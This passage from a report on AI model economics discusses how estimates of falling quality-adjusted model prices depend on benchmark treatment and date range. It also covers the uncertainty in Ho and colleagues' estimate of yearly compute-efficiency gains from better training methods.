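| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
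| Best estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

The rankings of 496 models with and without the six benchmarks again agreed at 0.998. But under the third treatment, removing those benchmarks reduced the yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%.

Zhu chose the first treatment in advance, and it doesn't establish that the trend changed. But it has a known weakness: its random draws use benchmark scores and not prices, which makes the link between capability and price look weaker than it is. A change in the scale then has less effect on the price trend. Zhu doesn't claim to know which treatment is right.

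Removing the benchmarks mainly changed the estimated price of capability. Under the third treatment, the extra price for one standard deviation of capability fell from 1.00 to 0.48 log points. The estimated rise in the average capability of models on sale hardly changed, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. The study is stronger evidence against trusting statistics built on a capability scale than against the capability trend itself. But measuring in standard deviations doesn't show whether the whole scale has stretched, so the small change in capability doesn't prove that every part of the trend is reliable.

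The price trend also depends on the dates it covers. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the fall in the main estimate, mostly because cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Starting one month later lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43, and there was no clear fall in prices in the first seven months of 2026. Quality-adjusted prices very probably fell faster than ordinary methods show, but how fast they fell is uncertain.

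Ho and colleagues had a similar problem when they used their scale to estimate how fast better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability:

yearly reduction factor = exp(b / k)

Here b is the capability gained each year without extra computing power, and k is the capability gained when computing power rises by a factor of about 2.7. Their central values, 0.297 and 0.168, imply that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. But k depends on the gaps in capability between small and large models in the same family, and only three families had enough data. The LLaMA 2 models gave a yearly reduction by a factor of 4, and the LLaMA 3.1 models gave a factor of 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates ranged from no reduction to a factor of 50.
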